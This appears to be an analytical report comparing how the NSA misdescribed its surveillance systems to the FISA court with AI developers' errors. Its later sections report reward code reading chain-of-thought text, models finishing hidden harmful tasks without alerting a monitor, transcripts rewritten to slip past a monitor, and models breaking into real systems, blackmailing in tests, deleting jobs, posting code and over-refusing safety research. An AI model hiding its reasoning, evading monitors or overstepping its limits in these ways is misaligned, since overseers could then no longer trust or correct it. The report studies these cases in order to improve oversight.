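The numbers mattered because Section 702 required procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring any communication whose participants it knew at the time to be in the United States. The government argued that it acquired domestic messages unintentionally, when its technical safeguards failed. Bates rejected this argument because the equipment was working as the NSA had designed it, and the agency now knew that it would collect some domestic messages.

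Bates nevertheless found that the targeting procedures satisfied the statute. Compliance depended on what the NSA knew about each communication at the moment of capture, and its equipment could not then identify a particular message as domestic. The agency could therefore be certain that it was collecting domestic messages and still be within the law. Bates thought this circumvented "the spirit" of the statute. The equipment's limits also worked in the NSA's favor, since the agency would have had to reject domestic messages if its equipment had been able to recognize them.

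The minimization procedures failed because they were written for single communications. They used the word "communication" to define what an analyst could keep, use or share, but one MCT could contain a foreign communication, a domestic one and an American's private message. How an analyst could handle it therefore depended on whether they applied the rule to the whole bundle or to each part.

The NSA had proposed to deal with this by training analysts and showing them a warning banner. Analysts would delete an MCT if they noticed a domestic message in it. An unrelated American's message would stay in the database, but analysts could use it only to protect someone's life. Messages that nobody opened would remain for five years. Bates ruled that these measures tended to preserve information the NSA had no reason to keep, and that they violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He approved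 most of the rest of the Section 702 program.

### Did the NSA understand its own system?

Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. The earlier two concerned phone records and a separate program that gathered internet metadata in bulk. The 2011 opinion establishes that the government's description was wrong and that the equipment had technical limits, but it leaves open why the description was wrong. Unlike the 2009 record, it does not describe officials as failing to understand their own system.

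The June answers suggest that at least some people at the NSA understood the basic design. The agency had built its equipment to capture a whole transaction whenever a selector appeared anywhere inside it, and had used the same techniques under every Section 702 authorization. The engineers could hardly have done that without knowing it. The Justice Department seems to have understood this only in April 2011. It conceded that earlier statements to the court "did not fully explain all of the means" of collection, but it did not say who had written them or what the writers knew.

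Vocabulary may have helped to hide the problem. Sworn affidavits had described the collection of "Internet communications", and the May letter still called a bundle of messages a single internet communication. In June the NSA said it preferred "transaction", because one internet communication could contain several logically separate ones. An engineer could have found the affidavits accurate while a judge reading them pictured one email. The NSA's private reading of "archived data" had caused similar trouble in 2009. Confusion over terms is a plausible explanation for the government's misstatements, though the government did not offer it.

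There is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that before the sample the NSA did not know its filter was letting domestic messages through. In 2008 the government had told the court that the filter was effective, and on 1 June 2011 it said it still believed so. Ten weeks later its own analysts had found ten cases in which the filter had failed. The agency had known how its equipment selected traffic without knowing what that traffic contained.

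After speaking to NSA officials and reviewing documents, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also reported finding no sign of a "conscious objective or desire" to exceed the authorizations. Their finding deserves some weight, but the government was investigating itself, and the question was about criminal intent. An official might have known that the judges had an incomplete picture without wishing to break the law.

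### The amended procedures

The law gave the government 30 days to correct the defects or stop the affected collection. The government chose to change how it handled messages after capturing them. At the hearing, NSA staff had said that separating messages at the point of capture was infeasible, and Inglis had warned that the agency could not foresee every change in internet traffic. "So the machinery will fail before we detect it," he told Bates. He also said the agency did not intend to repeat its manual review. A sample describes only the traffic of the period it was drawn from, and Bates noted that providers were constantly changing their services. Reviewers of AI systems would face the same limit if they used sampling.

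The new rules took effect on 31 October, and Bates approved them on 30 November. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA had to segregate the two kinds of transaction most likely to cause problems: those whose active user was in the United States and those whose active user it could not locate. Only specially trained analysts could open them. The analysts had to destroy any transaction in which they found a wholly domestic communication, and could release the others to the main database, permanently marked to show where they had come from.

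One of the court's legal advisers had raised almost this arrangement at the September hearing, asking whether the NSA could separate the problematic data and limit access to people with special training. Inglis had agreed that the agency could mark or segregate data on arrival, but he knew of no further processing that could sort it without a human. Under the new rules, trained people did the sorting that software could not do.

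Analysts elsewhere had to document a series of checks before using any message from an MCT, leaving a record for auditors. If a message belonged to an American or someone in the United States and had no connection to a target, they had to mark it where feasible and could use it only to protect against an imminent threat to life. The NSA also had to delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Bates warned that much would depend on how well the agency trained its staff.

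The court now had rules written for the program the agency was actually running, although the equipment kept capturing whole transactions and until 2017 the agency still collected messages that were solely "about" a target.

The NSA said it had no technical means of segregating the transactions it had already stored, so at first it applied only the rules' other restrictions to them. In April 2012 it told the court that it would delete all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011. It had finished by September, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), except for some data in repositories where the agency might no longer be able to tell which records had come from upstream collection.

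## Misunderstanding, concealment and strained interpretation: how to tell them apart

Judge Bates counted three substantial misrepresentations in less than three years, but they may have had different causes. An agency can leave a court with a wrong description in at least four ways. It may not know the truth (ignorance), it may know and keep quiet (concealment), it may know the facts but read the court's rules so generously that it sees nothing to report (strained interpretation), or it may have disclosed the facts in terms the judge did not understand (missed disclosure).

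Ignorance and missed disclosures both lead to gaps in understanding, while concealment is a lack of candor. Strained interpretation is harder to classify, because people can sincerely believe a reading that happens to suit them. An AI regulator who received a wrong description from a developer would have to work out which of these four explained it.

### Four tests

| Cause | Question to ask | Evidence that points to it |
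|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Did any one person know both the truth and what the agency had told the court? | Nobody knew both |
| Concealment | Did the agency volunteer the error? | Someone knew both and had a chance to speak, but the truth came from elsewhere |
| Strained interpretation | Who gained from the reading? | Doubtful words keep coming out in the agency's favor, and it defends its conduct even when nobody disputes the facts |
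| Missed disclosure | What had the judge read before approving? | An earlier filing contained the fact, in words an outsider could follow |

It also matters whether the error recurred. Once a court has corrected an agency's misunderstanding, the agency cannot use it to excuse the same error again. But one would expect a series of different errors if nobody fully understood the system.

These tests are limited because the agency holds most of the evidence about who knew what, and a wrong description can have several causes if several people worked on it. An agency can also choose to remain ignorant of something it could easily find out.

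### Did anyone act willfully in 2009?

On 28 January 2009, Judge Walton asked whether he should hold anyone in contempt, or refer anyone for investigation, over the false descriptions of the alert list. The Department of Justice said no. Civil contempt is meant to force someone to comply, and the NSA had already shut the list down and corrected its statements. That left criminal contempt, which required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that someone had willfully violated the order. The department took willfulness to include "deliberate or reckless disregard" of a court's order and said it had found neither.

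The department argued that the staff who ran the alert list were following legal advice, because NSA lawyers had approved the procedures for it. The lawyer who approved them had added a reminder about the RAS standard, which someone trying to evade the order would have been unlikely to do. According to the department, the first report to the court then repeated the misunderstanding, and everyone involved in drafting it believed the description. The department also pointed out that the government had notified the FBI's general counsel, the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's intelligence chief within about a month of the discovery.

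The August 2006 report itself contains better evidence of good faith. The NSA told the court there about some American numbers that it had put on the list because they had been in direct contact with a suspect foreign number. It promised to remove them after about 45 days of software work, to "avoid any appearance of circumventing the procedures". An agency trying to hide thousands of unapproved numbers probably would not have drawn attention to a problem with the same list.

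Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who covers surveillance, doubted the NSA's explanation in emptywheel's *Keith Alexander's Ignorance By Design*, written the day after the government released the files in 2013. She noted that General Alexander's remark about "no single person" came in a passage about legal compliance, where understanding the system's architecture was irrelevant. Alexander also relied on conversations with unnamed staff and hedged his conclusions with "it appears". The lawyers who had given the court wrong information could have said with more certainty what had happened, but they had avoided making sworn declarations of their own.

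The missing testimony is her strongest point. The five people who may have known what was on the list and also received the reports could easily have said whether they had read them. Without their sworn answers, concealment by one of them remains possible.

"Ignorance by design" is a different accusation, that an organization arranged not to know. If Wheeler was right, the agency could not have used its ignorance as a defense, because the department's definition of willfulness included recklessness. But the lawyer who drafted the first report had circulated it with a request to check that everything in it was true, which suggests he did not want to stay ignorant.

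The NSA gained from its reading of "archived data", which let it compare about 15,900 unapproved numbers with Americans' call records, but it gained nothing obvious from giving the court the wrong size for the list. Most likely, the people who set up the list relied on a strained interpretation, and the lawyer who described it got it wrong out of ignorance. The reviewer in the Signals Intelligence Directorate is harder to explain, because the department's claim that everyone thought the report accurate fits the reviewer only if "accurate" meant "legally correct".

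### The estimate that the NSA did not supply in 2011

The NSA was also ignorant of how many domestic messages were among the single communications because it had not estimated the number, though it could have done so much sooner. Once Bates asked, its analysts needed only 48 hours to check and found none, so concealment makes little sense as a motive. A more ordinary explanation is that the analysts had designed their sample to study bundles and had not thought about the other nine-tenths of the traffic as a separate problem. The agency still benefited from not checking, because it could offer a reassuring guess instead of a number until Bates pressed the point.

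Bates left the result of that check out of his opinion. He may have distrusted work done in two days, or he may not have seen how much the result weakened his estimate of 46,000. If he didn't see this, it was a small case of a court having the facts but not understanding them. The earlier affidavits about "Internet communications" are a better example of a disclosure the court may have missed, but a description that only an engineer would understand correctly is a poor way to inform a judge.

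### Five years of unauthorized internet metadata

The NSA's internet metadata program is much harder to excuse. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed the agency to collect in bulk the addressing information for emails and other internet traffic. She relied on FISA's pen register provision, which covers devices that record the numbers a phone dials, and limited the NSA to certain categories of data.

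Early in the program, the government admitted that the agency had exceeded those limits. It blamed poor management, too little involvement by compliance staff and a lack of internal checks, and it denied bad faith. The government then repeatedly assured the court that the NSA was collecting only what the judges had authorized. But the agency had been taking other data continuously since 2004, and nearly every record the program generated contained some. Bates set out this history in an opinion, apparently written in 2010, that the government released in 2013 with the date blacked out.

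Bates did not find that officials had lied, even though ignorance sounds like an absurd explanation. It would mean that for about five years nobody who understood the order checked even one typical record against it properly. Bates complained that the government had never fully explained the excess collection, and concluded that those responsible for oversight at the NSA had failed to do it effectively. He found it extraordinary that the NSA's end-to-end review had also missed the problem. The agency had used the same kind of review to find several unreported practices in the phone records program, but that success did not guarantee that the method would work here.

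The agency's own lawyers eventually found the excess data and the government reported it, which is evidence against concealment. But the problem recurred, which makes it hard to tell whether the agency was ignorant or indifferent. It had named a lack of internal checks as a cause the first time, yet five years later its checks still could not detect that almost every record contained unauthorized data.

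Bates let the program restart anyway, at 11 to 24 times its former volume by the government's estimate. He was stricter about the old records. The criminal statute he would raise again in 2011 applies only when officials know, or have reason to know, that the surveillance was unauthorized. He therefore barred the NSA from using data it could recognize as unauthorized, but not data it had no reason to suspect. This is a sensible way to decide who deserves punishment, but it can discourage an agency from investigating its own records, because it may lose the right to use data it could otherwise have kept using.

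The NSA ended the program in 2011.

### "Lack of candor" and the end of "about" collection

After the 2011 ruling, the NSA's rules prohibited analysts from searching upstream data with an American's identifier, because the captured bundles included unrelated messages. On 24 October 2016, the government told Judge Rosemary Collyer that analysts had been breaking this rule far more often than it had previously disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had been reviewing the problem, but officials had not mentioned the reviews at her 4 October hearing on the Section 702 program.

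Collyer attributed the silence to an institutional "lack of candor", as she recounted in her opinion of 26 April 2017. Of the cases in the public record, this one comes closest to concealment, because part of the agency knew about the violations while the court was considering the program. But the government disclosed them within three weeks, and Collyer called the failure institutional rather than saying that any particular official had set out to mislead her. The people at the hearing may not have known what the inspector general's staff had found. If so, this was another case of knowledge scattered across the agency, although a court can reasonably expect an agency to collect what its offices know before a hearing.

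The violations happened because some search tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to opt out. One NSA review covered six months of searches, in a single tool, for Americans whom the court had already allowed the agency to target abroad. About 85 percent of those searches broke the rules. After the mistaken phone records searches of April 2008, the NSA had changed that program's search tool so that analysts had to opt in, but eight years later it had not made the same change to all its search tools.

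The government could not persuade Collyer that it had solved the problem, and in March 2017 it proposed to stop collecting messages that were only "about" a target. It also agreed to destroy upstream data it had collected under the old rules. In return, analysts could search newly collected upstream data with Americans' identifiers. The changes improved privacy in one respect and weakened it in another, and they made the program easier to describe. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that Section 702 now prohibits the government from intentionally collecting messages that are only "about" a target.

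### The call records that the NSA deleted in 2018

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA sent them numbers that the surveillance court had approved. The companies returned the call records of those numbers and of their direct contacts (two hops). In 2017, 40 targets still produced more than 534 million records by the intelligence agencies' count, which included duplicates.

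In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had received under this system. Its analysts had noticed technical irregularities in the companies' data, and the agency had found that it held records it had no authority to receive and could not separate from the rest. Glenn Gerstell, then its general counsel, explained to the New York Times how this happened. A company would send a wrong number as one of a target's contacts. The number looked like any other, so the NSA sent it back to the companies for the second hop and received the call records of someone with no connection to the target.

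This is the clearest case of ignorance. The NSA's own analysts spotted the problem, and the agency made it public and gave up three years of data. In a report on the program released in 2020, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no instance of officials deliberately seeking records they knew the law prohibited. The agency also had little to gain, since the program had cost about $100 million and the board found that it gave the FBI unique information only twice, leading to one investigation.

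In June 2018 the NSA said it had dealt with the root cause, but later that year it again received records it should not have had. It shut the program down in early 2019. Even a perfect understanding of its own software would not have prevented the recurrence, because the faults lay in data from companies' systems. Deleting everything protected the people whose records the NSA had wrongly received, but made it harder to work out later how many there had been.

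### The FBI's filter

The FBI receives some of the communications collected under Section 702, and its agents may search them for Americans' messages. In 2024 Congress required agents to record a reason for each such search and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit the searches.

An FBI system also had an "advanced filter function" that let users choose a case file from a menu and see a list of the people who had been in contact with the surveillance targets and how often each appeared. Choosing a name brought up that person's communications. To the user, this probably felt like sorting a spreadsheet. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024. The FBI had not counted these searches, recorded reasons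 for them or obtained the required approvals.

In February 2025 the department told the surveillance court that choosing a name started a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The department had no historical data to judge whether past searches had followed the rules. The FBI turned the tool off at the department's direction, and the court was promised notice before the tool was used again.

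The official figures are less reassuring because they leave out the searches that the FBI never recorded. The court's 2025 opinion describes Justice Department reviews of 19,364 FBI searches, of which only 171, or 0.9 percent, failed the legal standard. The FBI's published count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The real number of searches may be slightly or much higher.

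The filter's users knew what it displayed but may not have known that choosing a name counted as a search. The FBI gained from the confusion, since its agents avoided paperwork and its search totals looked lower. Overseers found the problem, so the bureau gets little credit for candor. On this evidence, misunderstanding and strained interpretation are both plausible.

The same opinion contains a purer example of strained interpretation. An NSA system searched Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had targeted under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much of its collection abroad. Analysts did not check whether each search met the standard for Section 702 data. The government conceded that the executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA, but argued that internal policies made the two definitions match in practice. It had also warned that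 suspending the automated searches would "significantly degrade" the agency's reporting. The judge thought the government had not fully supported its conclusion and asked for more information. The unapproved phone numbers on the 2009 alert list had also come from targeting under this executive order.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to filtering tools that agencies use on the raw data. The New York Times made this public on 9 April. The American Prospect (2026), quoting that report, wrote that the ruling requires the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans' information. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says that the FBI had been using a second tool similar to the one it turned off, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", and that the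 NSA and the CIA had similar tools.

If this is correct, the Justice Department can no longer claim ignorance, because it had told the court a year earlier that choosing a name from such a list was a search, so strained interpretation fits better. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that the tools work on lists already drawn from the larger body of data. Government lawyers may have argued that an analyst who filters the results of one search is not making another. Goitein wants Congress to define a query as any search for an American's information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". The new tool might also differ from the old one in a legally important way, and only the opinion could settle that.

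Defenders of the program emphasize intent. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote on 25 March, eight days after the ruling, that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 reforms. The Justice Department did not deliver the opinion to Congress until April, according to a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which Ron Wyden's office reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). Himes's statement may still be true, but unrecorded searches leave little evidence, and people can break the rules for years without intending to abuse anyone.

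The opinion was still secret on 4 December 2026. The two Senate leaders had asked for its release by mid-May. In June, Senator Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, told colleagues that the administration had refused and that the opinion described "serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026). The 180-day statutory deadline to declassify it passed on 13 September (Baratta, 2026). The previous year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released the court's March opinion after 178 days (ODNI, 2025). The privacy group EPIC sued for the 2026 opinion on 24 November. In this dispute the court knows about the tools, but the government is withholding the court's account of them from the public.

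Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court still oversees collection under the existing authorizations. When those authorizations expire in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause, unless Congress passes a new law. Intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore Section 702, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not agreed on whether to include it.

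### When the system changes after approval

Changes after approval caused fewer of these failures than one might expect. From the beginning, or almost from the beginning, the alert list, the upstream bundles and the excess internet metadata all differed from what the judges had approved. Reports of every later change would not have revealed these differences to the court. Regulators need to check the first description of a system before they can rely on a list of changes to it.

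Several later failures began with a change, often a minor one. In November 2020 the FBI updated some software, and an apparent coding error stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The bureau improperly kept 72,391,011 items, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. FBI staff opened 130,514 items after they should have been deleted and passed on information from them 193 times. In another case, communications companies changed how their chat services worked, and FBI software began to label some messages as empty when they were not, which could prevent their deletion. The FBI cannot tell how often this happened, because it cannot distinguish the automatic labels from those its staff applied.

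The court now orders the government to report certain changes. For example, the government must promptly tell the court if the NSA changes its rule that a human analyst review Section 702 information before the agency sends it out. The government must also explain, within ten days of starting certain kinds of upstream collection, how it will avoid collecting messages "about" a target. These orders work for changes that somebody plans and recognizes as important. The FBI did not plan to stop deleting messages in 2020, so a duty to announce changes in advance would not have helped. Someone had to check afterward that the old messages were being deleted.

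Even a change to the reporting system can delay reports. When the NSA learns that a Section 702 target is in the United States or is an American, it has five business days to report this to its overseers. On 27 August 2024, it began moving its compliance reports to a new system. It filed 63 of these five-day reports late from June through August. From September through November, it filed 889 late, by an average of about 11 business days.

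## What AI developers do not know about their own pipelines and models

The NSA's systems were hard to understand, but the end-to-end review of 2009 could trace how they worked because people had written every part of them. AI developers also run large systems that people wrote, and make mistakes similar to the NSA's, but these systems produce a model whose behavior nobody wrote.

A careful audit of the code, logs and configuration files can show how a built system works, but it does not show what a trained model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. An auditor would have found that the reward code worked as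 intended, and the problem could be discovered only by moving the coin.

A regulator can reasonably require a developer to fix a pipeline configuration error before release, but not to explain the model's behavior fully, because no developer can do that yet.

### Faults in the systems that people built

Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly because it has publicly described many of its errors. The number of cases is therefore a poor guide to which developer makes the most mistakes.

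In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this at first looked like normal variation but was caused by three separate bugs in the systems that deliver the model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice.

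Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still identifying affected models late in the incident. At 18:30 on 12 September it added Opus 3, an older model, to those affected by the second bug. Ten minutes later it announced that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations for each. It declared the incident over on 17 September, more than a month after the first complaints could have reached it.

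These bugs lay outside the training pipeline, so someone who examined only the model could miss them. A reviewer who tested Claude in July might have described the model correctly and still been wrong about what customers were getting in August. The NSA's reviewers similarly missed the alert list while they were checking searches of the archive.

In a smaller case in March 2026, Anthropic shipped a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that included around 500,000 lines of internal source code in roughly 1,900 files, Fortune (2026) reported. The company blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data. Ignorance of this kind is easy to correct, since anyone could have found the mistake by opening the package and listing the files.

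The errors in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were more dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

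An engineer could have found the misconfigured connection with an ordinary check of the network, but the check would not have predicted how the models behaved once they could reach outside systems. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In a later system card (a developer's description of a new model and its tests), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after these incidents.

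### A statement about reasoning text

The closest parallel to the NSA's alert list involves the chain of thought, or reasoning text, in which recent models work through a problem before answering. Developers search this text, usually with the help of other models, for signs that a model is planning something it should not do.

A model's written reasoning is less useful as evidence if training rewards the model for how that reasoning looks. Suppose a model writes "I can't solve this, so I'll fake the test result" and gets a lower score for writing it. The model may learn to stop faking results, or it may only learn to stop mentioning it. Developers therefore try to keep reasoning text away from the reward code, the software that scores each attempt at a task.

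In December 2025, Anthropic wrote in an addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had not rewarded or penalized the model for anything in its reasoning text during reinforcement learning, the stage of training driven by rewards. It said the same about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has not listed these three models among those affected by the later errors, so the statement may well have been true when it first appeared.

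That was not true of the next model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, published in February 2026, that a technical error had let reasoning text affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected episodes all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training.

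That same month, in a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic wrote that its training gave models no direct incentive to make their reasoning "appear in any particular way". A footnote qualified this claim by discussing old training transcripts, but it left out the error the company had just disclosed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted copy of the report and published its review on 12 March (METR 2026).

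A much larger correction came nearly four weeks later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April and on a new model called Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that reward code had access to reasoning text in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected three areas of training: operating a computer by clicking and typing, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gave no percentage. The February system card had therefore reported one leak but not a second that affected the same model.

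In the April document, Anthropic added one word to the sentence about incentives, writing that it did not "generally" train models in ways that created such an incentive.

This closely resembles what happened with the alert list. The NSA told the court that the numbers on the list met the RAS standard, but the alert process used thousands that did not. Anthropic wrote that its training did not directly shape how reasoning looked, but reward code in three areas of training had access to that reasoning. In both cases the writers seem to have described the system as its designers intended it to work, and later documents repeated the description. Neither organization went straight from finding one fault to finding the next. The NSA came across its second faulty tool only after the government had told the court that the alert list needed no further action.

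Some differences favor Anthropic. No court had forbidden it to use reasoning text in training. It disclosed both errors itself, and the correction came about eight weeks after the sabotage report, compared with more than two years for the alert list. But outsiders do not know whether anyone at the company both knew what the reward code could access and had read the published statements. That was also the most important unanswered question about the NSA's staff.

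### How the error could have lasted

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, offered an explanation in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and labeled it as speculation. It suggested that many groups had been building practice environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning text, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing this. If that is right, Anthropic had the same distributed ignorance as the NSA.

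Redwood also counted a third incident, involving the older model Opus 4. The reasoning text had reached the reward signal, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. An audit would have struggled to catch the problem, because audits compare a system with its requirements and staff had no clear requirement on this point.

Redwood suggested reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes, which would have made the larger error easy to detect. If 8 percent of episodes were faulty, the chance of drawing at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98 percent. At the smaller error's rate of 0.01 percent, 100 episodes would have given only a 1 percent chance of including a faulty one, and an inspector would have needed about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, even though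 a rare fault that falls late in training could still affect the finished model.

Redwood estimated that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process to catch such faults somewhat reliably before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. These are guesses by outsiders who had not seen the pipeline, and Redwood acknowledged that a developer might lack a representative sample of environments before its first training run. The inspector would also have to know that the reward code was not supposed to have access to the reasoning. Even if the estimates were ten times too low, the check would take little work for a company of Anthropic's size.

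Even a perfect inspection of the reward code would have missed another influence. Early in training, each new Claude model learns from transcripts of earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, this line goes back to models that had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. To find this influence, an auditor would need the history of the whole model family as well as the current model's code.

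### What the exposure did to the models

Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. One relevant test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary job and a harmful side job and instructs it to finish both without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, whereas earlier models had almost never succeeded.

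A test on mathematics problems gave a more reassuring result. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning text with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed any information hidden in odd wording or punctuation. The model performed no worse, so it was not relying on a private code for these problems. The test cannot show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning text altogether.

The February system card shows how an undiscovered fault can make an explanation incomplete. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret side job in its reasoning in 26 percent of SHADE-Arena cases, down from 74 percent for Opus 4.5. It suggested two possible causes: the model had learned from earlier models' reasoning, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its ordinary answers, which training does reward. It did not list a third possible cause, the larger exposure. That exposure may have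 contributed little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guessed that accidental exposure was not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. But developers need a correct account of a model's training to explain its learned behavior, and the account Anthropic published in February was wrong.

### The same mistake at OpenAI

OpenAI also gave a reassuring description, writing that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that its chain of thought is "a private space" where it can think anything without punishment. In its article on Anthropic's errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping reasoning text out of training.

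The praise soon proved premature. OpenAI built software to detect automatically when reasoning text had reached the reward signal, ran it over past training runs, and found several where it had. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the incident. Graders, which are models that score other models' work, had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of training episodes. OpenAI's own staff found the error, but only because someone had built a tool to look for it, and only after the company had released affected models.

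OpenAI then investigated whether the error had done any harm. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they awarded. The models' "monitorability score", which measures how much an observer can learn from their reasoning, also changed little during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on this score.

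Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It was less sure about rare effects. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning it, and an overall score would barely change. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

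Redwood's review makes an arithmetic error that overstates the scenario somewhat. It puts the share of episodes involved at 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent is 1.5 in 100,000. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because even a very small share of a huge training run may exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on the subject. The review also says that reasoning text was exposed in 8 percent of episodes for three Claude models, but Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview. Even careful outside reviewers can add their own errors to the description of a system.

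### Why a complete map would not be enough

An engineer who suspected a problem with the NSA's alert process could have found the instruction that compared incoming records with the list and read what it did. A model has no comparable instruction, because nobody assigns a function to any of its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many parameters together represent an idea such as "this is a test", and the same parameters help to represent unrelated ideas. The developer can print every parameter and follow every multiplication from question to answer without learning why the model gave that answer.

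Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. To stop Opus 4.5 from doing the same, Anthropic removed the kinds of training material that it suspected of encouraging such remarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared an early version of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 and found that the remarks had fallen by about half, from 26.5 to 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning text and from 36.3 to 17.1 percent with it.

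As training continued, the remarks became more frequent again, and Anthropic reported that the finished model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. The institute's figures were for a version that the company never released. Anthropic knew what it had removed and what it had kept, but wrote that it could not fully determine where the behavior came from. Its best guess was that it had trained the model to think about why a user might be asking something, and the model had learned to consider testing as one of the reasons.

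Developers can sometimes find the cause of a learned behavior after they notice it. One recent Claude model refused too many legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. According to Anthropic, researchers traced the refusals to an imbalance between sets of safety training data, which had made the model react to certain features of a prompt's style. They showed by experiment that these features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance. Anthropic also warns that each piece of training data can look harmless on its own even when the data as a whole trains unwanted behavior. An inspector who approved the data item by item could miss such a problem.

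Other behaviors take much longer to correct. Claude models resorted to blackmail in some artificial test scenarios. Anthropic believes the tendency came from the first stage of training, on a very large body of text, and the company took several months to develop countermeasures.

A developer may also have to decide whether to use a model before it can explain the model's behavior. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally when, as it later wrote in the model's system card, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". One early version posted internal code on a public web page, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In two other incidents, the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from the company's computing cluster. Monitoring had shown loosely similar behavior during training, but staff could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

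Anthropic attributes this conduct mainly to the model generalizing wrongly from its training, which the company would not expect to be directly visible in the training data. It suspects that mistakes staff made in building some practice environments also contributed, so this case involves both kinds of ignorance. Before training, the company checks its environments for ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The check caught many faults but missed others, and Anthropic has not measured how well it works.

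Anthropic has tested part of the system that watches models during training. The monitor flagged about 90 percent of a set of realistic cheating methods often enough for staff to treat them as severe. One method it did not catch reliably was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. When researchers let Mythos Preview rewrite its transcripts up to 50 times, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of the methods the monitor had previously caught fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Given the errors with reasoning text, a regulator would want to confirm that in the code.

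### What interpretability can establish

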